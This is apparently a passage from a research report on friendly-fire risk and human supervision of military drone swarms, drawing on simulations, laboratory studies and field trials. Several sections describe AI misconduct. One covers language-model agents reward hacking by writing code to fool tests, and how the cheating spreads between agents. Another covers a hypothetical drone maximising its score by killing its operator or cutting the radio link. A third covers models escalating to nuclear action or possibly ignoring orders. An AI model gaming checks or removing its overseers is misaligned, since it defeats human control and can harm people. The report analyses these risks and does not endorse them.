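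The underwater search shows how much a swarm can depend on its links. The vehicles divide up an area, and some drop out at random. A lost vehicle's findings count only if it shared them with a neighbour, and survivors that hear of the loss can take over its share of the search. Across 9.72 million runs, average coverage depended mainly on this effective size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{V R_s}{\lambda A}\,(N-1)$$

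*V* is speed, *R<sub>s</sub>* is sensor range, λ is the rate at which each vehicle drops out, *A* is the area and *N* is the number of vehicles. Without communication, *N* replaces *N* − 1. The swarm covers nearly the whole area once *N*<sub>eff</sub> reaches 1 if its vehicles communicate, but full coverage takes an *N*<sub>eff</sub> of more than 10 if they don't. For vehicles that sense objects 10 metres away and travel 10 kilometres on average before dropping out, that means about 11 vehicles per square kilometre with communication and more than 100 without.

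An army that sized its swarm assuming its links would work could therefore have far too few vehicles under jamming. The difference between working and jammed links would probably be smaller at sea, because in the simulation every vehicle learns of a loss either immediately or never.

In the chase, a program repeatedly assigns defenders to targets, and communication is perfect. The number of defenders needed grows with the two-thirds power of the number of targets, so eight times as many targets require four times as many defenders. Optimising all routes together may reduce that to twice as many defenders, though the calculation might take too long during an attack. Clark and colleagues present all these formulas as properties of their models and leave validation on hardware to later work.

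### Simulations that count hits on friends

Few known simulations count friendly kills, and the clearest example involves fighter jets. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train software to fly simulated jets. The software earned 1 to 2 points for shooting down an enemy and lost 2 for being shot down, 2 for shooting down a friend and 5 for leaving the map.

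The researchers then tried a harsher rule that also took 2 points from the friendly victim. They compared the two rules over 1,000 battles with two jets on each side. The harsher rule reduced friendly kills, but the jets fought more cautiously and more battles ended in a draw. The researchers concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance, and they kept the lighter penalty. They charted the number of friendly kills but did not state a rate.

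Whoever sets the scores therefore partly determines how often such software hits its friends. Under the lighter penalty, a jet that shoots down two enemies and one friend still nets between 0 and 2 points. An army that wanted to protect its pilots would set a much larger penalty for hitting them, and might have to accept more draws.

The friendly-fire rate in this simulation would be a poor guide to real swarms anyway. The jets always know who is a friend and where everyone is, so they presumably hit friends only when those friends stray into the line of fire. Leaving out mistaken identity makes friendly fire rarer than it would be in a real swarm. But the jets also all fly at the same height, which probably puts friends in the line of fire more often than in a real swarm.

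*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a later simulator, from much the same group, in which the jets can climb and dive. Its scores include no penalty for hitting a friend. The software learns to shoot in one-on-one duels, where it observes only itself and the nearest enemy. A separate commander program does observe the nearest friendly jet, but it only tells each pilot program whether to attack, manoeuvre for position or defend. If the cannon can hit friendly jets, nothing in this training teaches the software to hold its fire.

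### Language models in command

The simulation in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) includes mistaken identity, though not between friendly drones. Language models direct four drones that defend an area against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. In one version, a single model commands all four drones. In another, each drone has its own model and an auction assigns tasks. In the third, each drone's model decides alone.

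In 240 runs per arrangement, intruders got through 32 percent of the time against the single commander, 29 percent against the independent drones and 15 percent against the auction team. The independent drones often chased the same intruder and left others alone. The commander assigned scouting in only 16 of 39,077 orders.

Network problems seemed to hurt the commander most. Short radio range raised its failure rate by 18 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 36), while the auction team did about as well as before. Losing messages in bursts, as a jammer might cause, raised the commander's failure rate by 10 points, but the interval includes zero. When one drone falsely reported an intruder's position, the commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 runs. These results fit the case against relying on one controlling computer, but the runs used only four drones,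 so they are weak evidence about swarms of a hundred.

How much to delegate to an AI commander depended heavily on the model. When a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could only choose among preset options in the auction, intruders got through in 15 percent of runs. When it could rewrite the weights used to score tasks, they got through in 53 percent. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better with the same freedom. In runs with four intruders and a perfect network, its team failed in 7 of 30, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheap model. When a drone sent false reports, the stronger model failed in 4 of 60 runs and the cheap model in 22.

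Ullah and colleagues then added a bird and two civilian drones, and gave the models a picture of each object. A defender that collided with the bird or a civilian drone was lost. The cheap model's teams lost 12 of their 60 defenders this way, 11 of them to civilian drones, while the stronger model's teams lost none of their 40.

When the intruders' pictures showed drones built from stuffed birds, however, the stronger model left real intruders alone in about 60 percent of its decisions, up from 1 to 16 percent, depending on its role. Adding one sentence to its instructions, that some intruders might be disguised as birds, lowered this to between 0 and 25 percent. The cheap model still let many of them go. Such a warning may also increase the risk of friendly fire, because a model that becomes suspicious of harmless-looking objects could start attacking friendly ones.

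The simulation cannot show whether that would happen, because every defender has its teammates' exact positions, even with the radio cut off, and no defender can choose a teammate as a target. The simulation also pauses while a model produces an answer. The stronger model took a median of 5.7 seconds to answer, but only a tenth of a second passed in the simulation. At the scale that Ullah and colleagues suggest, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover more than 100 metres while it waited. Some of the stronger model's advantage would probably disappear in a real attack.

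A larger model is not always more reliable. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) compares four small models that moved agents between guarded gates as vehicles appeared. The smallest, Gemma-2B, succeeded every time, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every test that involved an unknown vehicle or several events at once. Some models sent several agents to the east gate and left other gates unguarded. Each move may have looked reasonable, but together they broke the mission's rules. The comparison used only ten test commands, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

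The US Air Force has tested AI on the planning that staff officers do before a mission. In the DASH-2 experiment, AI produced attack plans about 400 times as fast as people, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked. Nellis Air Force Base reported that in the next experiment, DASH-3, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one of the tools also made fewer errors than people.

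The 97 percent is the best tool's score, so it is weak evidence of how well a tool would perform if an army chose it without such a contest. A plan judged viable can also still kill friendly troops if it relies on an old map. The Air Force describes the tools as AI algorithms, which may or may not mean language models.

In an earlier experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would escalate a conflict. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play military or foreign-policy decision-makers for rival countries. All five tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Those models are several generations old, so how often they escalated or chose such actions is a poor guide to how current models would behave. The 2026 paper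 infers that a model might ignore direct orders if it decided that the benefits of a nuclear strike outweighed the harm. This inference goes well beyond the experiment, which tested what the models chose as leaders and did not measure whether they would obey a superior.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also break a rule because another agent in their group did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a language model. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions were to report the problem if they could not finish, and not to write code to fool the test.

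In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. When the instructions included one extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without that sentence.

Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, which made up about four-fifths of the total, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

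Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating reached 30 percent of agents after three rounds, or 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings. In separate team experiments, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Once it had, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 percent when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted.

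Some newer models resisted better than the older GPT-4.1, but not all did. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra, while GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Drones that read one another's records could copy in the same way. Suppose a swarm must not attack within 500 metres of a road that friendly trucks use. One drone breaks the rule, and the swarm's log records "target destroyed". The other drones now have an example of a forbidden attack recorded as a success. Designers could have the log record whether each attack was permitted as well as whether it hit. They could also make each drone record its own identification of a target before it sees its neighbours' labels, which would keep the drones' votes independent.

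This danger applies only to swarms whose software learns from examples during a mission, as language models do. Drones that follow a fixed auction procedure can spread bad data, but they cannot learn to disregard a rule. Vaid's agents were also solving programming problems and had time to read files and run tests, whereas a drone may have only seconds.

The experiments also put unusual pressure on honest agents, because honest code always failed. A swarm would face similar pressure if all the enemy tanks moved into the forbidden strip beside the road, because it could not then complete its mission within the rules.

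Clearing a drone's memory between missions might limit the damage. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

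### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The best-known story of an AI drone turning on its own side spread widely online in 2023, after a US Air Force colonel reportedly described a simulated drone that had killed its operator. *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported a spokesperson's reply that the Air Force had run no such simulation and that the scenario was "a hypothetical thought experiment".

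The thought experiment does point to a possible design fault. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing when its operator calls off an attack. Software that maximises its score would gain by getting rid of the operator or cutting the radio link. The designers could also award 10 points for obeying an order to stop, but the drone might then gain by provoking such orders.

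The story provides no basis for estimating how likely a drone is to attack its operator, because it comes with no program, number of runs or count of attacks. A simulation could produce such an attack only if it included an operator the drone could harm and the software learned that harming the operator raised its score. The simulated fighter jets trained by trial and error had no human operator to attack.

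### From simulation to the field

A simulation can include the right kinds of failure and still get their frequency wrong. Clark and colleagues ran their simulated underwater search 10,000 times for each setting, so the standard error of the average coverage is at most half a percentage point. But more runs would not reveal an error in the assumed failure rate. If real vehicles drop out twice as often as the planner assumed, the swarm's effective size is half what the planner expects.

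Enemy behaviour is even harder to simulate accurately. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes software meant to recognise hostile swarms and notes that no public dataset of real ones exists. Its developers therefore invented the swarms' patterns of coordination. A very simple statistical method could tell these patterns apart with 99.5 percent accuracy, which suggests that the invented swarms were too easy to recognise. A real enemy would try to disguise its swarm. The developers also simulated civilian flights, and these closely matched real flight data.

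People can also cause part of the gap between simulations and field results. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) compares one shift of a field exercise, run for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with repeated simulations of the same mission plan. In the field, vehicles blocked one another in more places. The human commander kept issuing new orders during the shift, and blockages increased when new orders came in. The simulations omitted those orders and followed the original plan. It is unclear from a single shift how much of the difference was chance. The omission still matters for friendly fire, because a new order can send drones towards troops who are still working from the old plan, and a simulation without such orders would never show that accident.

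## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automated weapons

Armed forces often rely on a human supervisor to catch a swarm's mistakes. In experiments, people catch some of the software's mistakes, but they do much worse when they cannot check its advice themselves or when several drones need attention at once. Most of the experiments used members of the public, students or small groups of trained personnel, and none of those described below used a real armed swarm. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes supervision fail than of how often it would fail in combat.

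### Changing an answer on an AI's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military-style task. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

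An adviser then offered its own identification in, on average, eight rounds out of nine, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, so participants probably switched in a little under half of the disagreements.

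The effect of the AI label depended on how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst if the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for an AI if it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished AI to do better than a half-trained analyst. Harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. The experiment cannot separate the effects of time pressure and the poorer view.

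Participants with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

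Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, though, because the AI was right half the time. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with the least AI background were correct in about 50 percent of their changes, and those with the most were correct in nearly 70 percent. Experience may therefore help people choose when to follow an AI, as well as making them follow it less.

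### From civilians to trained crews

Trained operators may respond to advice differently from the civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, who got an average of 2.65 out of five right in practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Somebody who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by following advice, but a trained operator gives up a good judgement for a possibly worse one. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of civilians on the grounds that fairly junior personnel would do this job, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public.

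A later experiment found that trained people behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier test rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians.

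Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following its advice was about 8 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 12) and 18 percent for civilians (15 to 21). These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft probably does not explain the whole gap. Military training might explain the rest, but the two surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the task.

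Real supervisors may do worse than the cadets did. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's advice, while a swarm's display may show the software's label from the start. Kahn and colleagues also tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. That failure is closer to the error of an on-the-loop supervisor who lets a wrong attack go ahead. Trained crews do sometimes defer to a faulty machine, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

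People deferred more in an experiment that made the stakes vivid and the evidence hard to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it contained enemies or allies before deciding whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

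When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of trials, but only 54 percent of their final answers were right after a disagreement. Reversing the same share of answers at random would have left about 46 percent correct, so participants were not simply giving in. They were also less likely to reverse if they had first identified the target as an ally, which would give friendly troops some protection if it carries over to combat.

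Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create doubt, not to resemble real targeting, so 58 percent is not an estimate for drone crews. But the result is a reason to be wary of what operators report about themselves, since Holbrook's participants might have described themselves the same way as those in *Robots in the moral loop*. In that field study of advice on military moral decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several wrote that they distrusted a computer's morals.

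### How many drones one person can manage

Engineers estimate how many robots one person can manage with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, presented as a way to compare designs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two times that it depends on. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The estimate is

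$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, an operator can attend to six others while the first flies alone. Adding the first drone, which is the "plus one," gives a total of seven.

At seven drones, however, the operator is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell markedly when people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping the operator within that threshold would lower the limit to just under five drones.

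The formula also assumes that the drones need the operator's attention one at a time. Suppose all seven find targets at the same moment and will attack in 30 seconds unless the operator vetoes the attack. At 10 seconds per target, the operator can check three, and the other four drones attack unchecked. Swarms that time their attacks to land together are especially prone to this problem.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time that drones spend waiting, *WT*:

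$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

An average wait of 20 seconds reduces the limit in the example from seven drones to three. Drones wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that they need help.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated armed drones. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The 36 percent cut was for operators whose software armed and fired automatically unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each display, so the exact figures are uncertain.

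The formula fails in the opposite direction when an operator commands the group as a unit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots, and notes that giving one order to many robots spreads the interaction time among them. If a single 10-second order directs 50 drones, each takes up 0.2 seconds of the operator's time, and the formula gives a limit of 301 drones. This might be a fair estimate for steering, and commanders in DARPA's exercises did direct large groups this way. But the estimate is useless for checking targets, because if those 50 drones find 20 possible targets, the operator still needs more than three minutes to spend 10 seconds on each.

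Neglect is also not always harmful when an operator commands drones as a group. The drones need time to rearrange themselves after an order, so an operator who sees them in disarray and immediately sends another may make things worse. Crandall and colleagues also derived fan-out for identical robots that work independently, whereas drones in a swarm react to one another.

Recent experiments have found similar limits on how many drones a person can watch individually. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots used a three-dimensional display to supervise simulated drones that inspected buildings. They kept track of five to ten drones, but with 15 they mostly reacted to alerts. An operator who waits for alerts will miss a friendly vehicle that the software has labelled hostile with high confidence, because that label would not trigger an alert.

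The number of drones an operator supervises can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and report the colour of one that vanished. Changes of two or four drones between clips made no clear difference to accuracy. After a jump of eight or more, people did worse than when the number stayed the same. An operator may therefore be least reliable just after a second group of drones joins the attack. Adding the drones a few at a time might help, if that is possible during the battle.

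### Long watches and sudden takeovers

A supervisor may also have almost nothing to do for an hour and then have to act within seconds. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes Mackworth's finding that people who watched a simulated radar display for rare signals became markedly worse at spotting them within the first 30 minutes. Many later experiments found the same decline, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that it does not always appear and that either too much or too little work can make it worse.

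An operator who notices a problem must still find its cause and choose the right response. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, people who passively supervise reliable automation can struggle with both. In the tank mission, an operator might look up after 40 quiet minutes and see a drone turning towards a road. It could be chasing a tank, following its lost-link rule or attacking a friendly truck, and each calls for a different order. In the last case, the drone may hit the truck before the operator works out what it is doing.

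Better software can make supervisors worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose software is wrong about 10 percent of objects and a wary supervisor catches 70 percent of its errors, so errors on 3 percent of objects get through. If a new version is wrong about only 2 percent of objects, but the supervisor relaxes and catches 30 percent of its errors, 1.4 percent get through. That is still an improvement, mostly because of the software, but a planner who assumed the supervisor would keep catching 70 percent would expect only 0.6 percent.

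Fatigue may affect judgement even when accuracy does not fall. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 trained military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They searched sonar images of the seabed for threats, with software that highlighted possible targets in three of the four sessions. Their accuracy with the software held steady as they tired, but it was no better than in the session without it. That session took place while they were alert, so the software may have made up for some of their tiredness. They also became more confident about objects they had wrongly reported as threats. A tired supervisor might therefore be harder to talk out of a mistaken attack, even if such mistakes are no more common.

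### Displays that give reasons

Telling supervisors how far to trust the software can help. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But an operator learns nothing about the particular vehicle on the screen from a description of past testing. A confidence score for each vehicle would be more useful, if it stayed reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

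Kahn and colleagues report from earlier research that AI explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people check the evidence themselves work better. For example, a swarm's display could show the operator an image and ask for an identification before revealing the software's label. The operator would then form an opinion independently, but each target would take several seconds longer.

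Advice can also distract operators. One of Cummings and Mitchell's displays predicted when the operator would be overloaded and recommended schedule changes. Operators fixated on perfecting the schedule, and in the harder sessions they took longer to notice problems than operators who only had to veto.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in about 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change. It covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so one would expect if it counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four rounds out of nine). The comparison between the groups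 is more informative. Cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad advice but not visibly better at accepting good advice.

Experiments on face matching provide clearer evidence that a human check can add errors. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated recognition system. Most did better with the system than without it, but their interventions tended to make the results worse than the system's own.

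For friendly fire, the type of error a supervisor adds matters. Suppose a swarm's software declares 1,000 objects hostile, of which 20 are friendly. A supervisor who vetoes half of the attacks on friends and 5 percent of the attacks on enemies saves 10 friendly units and lets 49 enemies go. By the face-matching measure, which counts every error equally, this supervisor adds more errors than they remove. A commander might still accept the trade, unless the 49 enemies go on to kill more than 10 friendly crews.

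Supervisors can start an attack on friendly forces only if they can overrule the software and order attacks, not just veto them. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

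## Field trials of swarms and what testing can prove

Field trials expose a swarm to wind, flat batteries and failing radio links, which most simulations and laboratory tasks leave out. They could also show how often real swarms fail, but organisers seldom publish the failures. Even a long run of successes is weaker evidence about friendly fire than it seems, especially if no friendly forces were on the range.

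### OFFSET's last exercise

The best documented open trial is OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that began in 2017 and sent swarms into mock towns at US Army training sites. Its last field exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one of the two teams fared there. The team hoped to bring at least 250 robots, but *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* gives the fleet size as 183, with 44 ground vehicles and 139 aircraft. The robots were small commercial models costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each.

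A single "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. The commander chose a task, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and a central computer picked suitable robots nearby and sent them instructions over a mobile-phone network. The robots then planned their own routes. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

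Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes, but their figure of 100 includes simulated robots and counts every vehicle used during a two-hour shift, not the number moving at any one time. On 16 November, the team set out 91 real robots and planned to launch them all at once in front of visiting officials. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them deployed. The team later added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles during the shift.

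Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these to produce a workload score every five seconds. Only about 3 percent of the 12,181 scores over 12 shifts reached the level classed as overload, but they came in bursts. While the officials were watching, 16 percent of the scores were at that level. The longest unbroken spell, on another day, lasted more than four minutes.

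These scores probably understate the strain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual workload using a model of one person supervising one large drone. Both commanders had helped build the system, so an ordinary soldier might find it harder to use.

### Failed launches, lost links and a late recall

The study measured the commanders' workload and gives no overall failure rate for the robots, but it does describe individual shifts. On 16 November, 17 robots, nearly a fifth of those set out, did not deploy in the first 35 minutes, although some may have been waiting rather than broken. Two days later, a commander ordered five drones to launch together for a task that needed several at once, and only one took off.

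The shift on 17 November went worse. The network kept failing for the first hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every robot. When they launched the swarm, in gusts of up to 45 kilometres an hour, drones of one older model began to fall almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions, and the commander could not issue orders until the team restored the data. The first attempt to recall the older model came about six minutes after the launch. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 7 kilometres, so an armed swarm might have finished its attack before anyone could call it off.

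On other occasions, the link worked but the data arrived late. One commander said, "We were flying blind," recalling orders given when the displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

The same commander described a danger to the team's own people. The software that assigned tasks chose real and simulated robots alike, so in one shift the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could hurt the safety crew. The danger arose because the software took no account of the people standing in the launch area, not because a drone had misidentified anyone.

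OFFSET did not test whether robots could tell friends from enemies. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, bombs and non-combatants, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table. Adams and colleagues list no tag for friendly troops. They expect that software which had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, which could add to the commander's workload. Live video might help a commander check a target, but in earlier exercises the team found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable. These limits are a problem for any plan that relies on an operator to veto attacks.

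The exercise did not test what happens when allied swarms share the same streets, although two were deployed at once. In the last days, a second team, led by Northrop Grumman, deployed its own swarm at the same time as the first, with 181 vehicles on site for the final shift. DARPA gave each team half of the town, and the teams did not communicate directly. Separating them was sensible for safety, and one commander found it easy to keep the swarms apart.

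### The Navy's drone boats

In 2025 the US Navy had a series of accidents off California with drone boats that it eventually wants to operate in swarms. *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that more than a dozen boats failed during a May exercise. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life.

In June a drone boat capsized the vessel that was towing it out to sea. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was presumably impossible while it was tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat overturned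 and threw its captain into the water. The drone boat then turned and came towards the captain, who had no way to take control of it. Another captain steered between them, and a third vessel pulled the man out.

In July one boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix its software, another rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents, but said it tested drones through a "competitive and iterative approach". L3Harris, which supplied the software in the June accident, defended its product and said the operator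 who caused the problem was not its employee.

Some of these problems are specific to boats. A stalled boat stays in the path of those behind it, whereas drones can fly over one another, and quadcopters don't need towing to their launch point. The command faults apply more readily to drones. Anyone can put a swarm into the wrong mode by mistake, and Swarm Forge plans to combine software from several companies, which could create the same kind of communication trouble. The June accident also shows that command reliability is an incomplete measure, because the boat received and promptly carried out a command that nobody had meant to send.

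The boats now have a physical button that blocks such commands, and they display their mode prominently. A button is little help once a hundred drones are in the air. The boats may have improved since. Sandboxx (2026) reports that boats of the same type, running Anduril's software, struck a decommissioned American warship in a Pacific exercise in 2026. But the target was a hulk about 250 metres long, so the strike is a poor test of whether the boats can tell friend from foe.

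### Trials in 2026

The Swedish drone that chose its own target flew in January 2026 in Karlskoga, at a demonstration hosted by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. People defined its mission and, as Amir notes, drew the map it relied on. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software's developer, Scaleout, lists three types of target: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The drone estimated each object's position, ranked the objects by a weighted score and pursued the highest-ranked one. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that it ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, which was perhaps standing in for one of the listed types, and dropped an explosive on it.

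If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the target's last known position and resumed the pursuit once it recognised the target again. The software could locate an object to within one or two metres, but that figure does not measure how well it could tell whose object it was. Scaleout acknowledges that fog and low-contrast terrain made recognition difficult for its models, but does not report how many mistakes they made.

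Neither account mentions friendly vehicles or decoys on the range. If none were there, the drone could not have attacked a friendly vehicle, however bad its recognition was. The trial may not have tested a lost link either. Scaleout describes a mission without a network connection, but according to InternetUA, a standby pilot had a continuous link to the drone and never needed it. Only one drone flew, so the trial did not test coordination between drones, which Scaleout calls "the logical next step".

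Other recent trials have added live weapons or newer software, mostly with far fewer vehicles than OFFSET. An Auterion operator commanded three armed drones in Florida, and the company told Resilience Media that it had also shown swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters that take off and relay footage to soldiers below. TechSpot reports that in a closed test in California, a large AI model planned a mission and delegated it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone, which destroyed a target.

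None of these accounts describes friendly vehicles near the targets or gives a failure rate. Companies also choose which tests to announce. If a swarm fails ten of 20 tests and its maker publicises only the ten successes, the public record shows no failures.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a swarm flies *n* missions in which it could attack a friendly vehicle, and never does. If each mission independently has a probability *p* of such an attack, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

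$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once *n* reaches a few dozen. The table gives rounded values from the exact formula.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success like the one in Sweden would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, even if friendly vehicles were present. If none were, the trial did not test for friendly fire. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1 percent.

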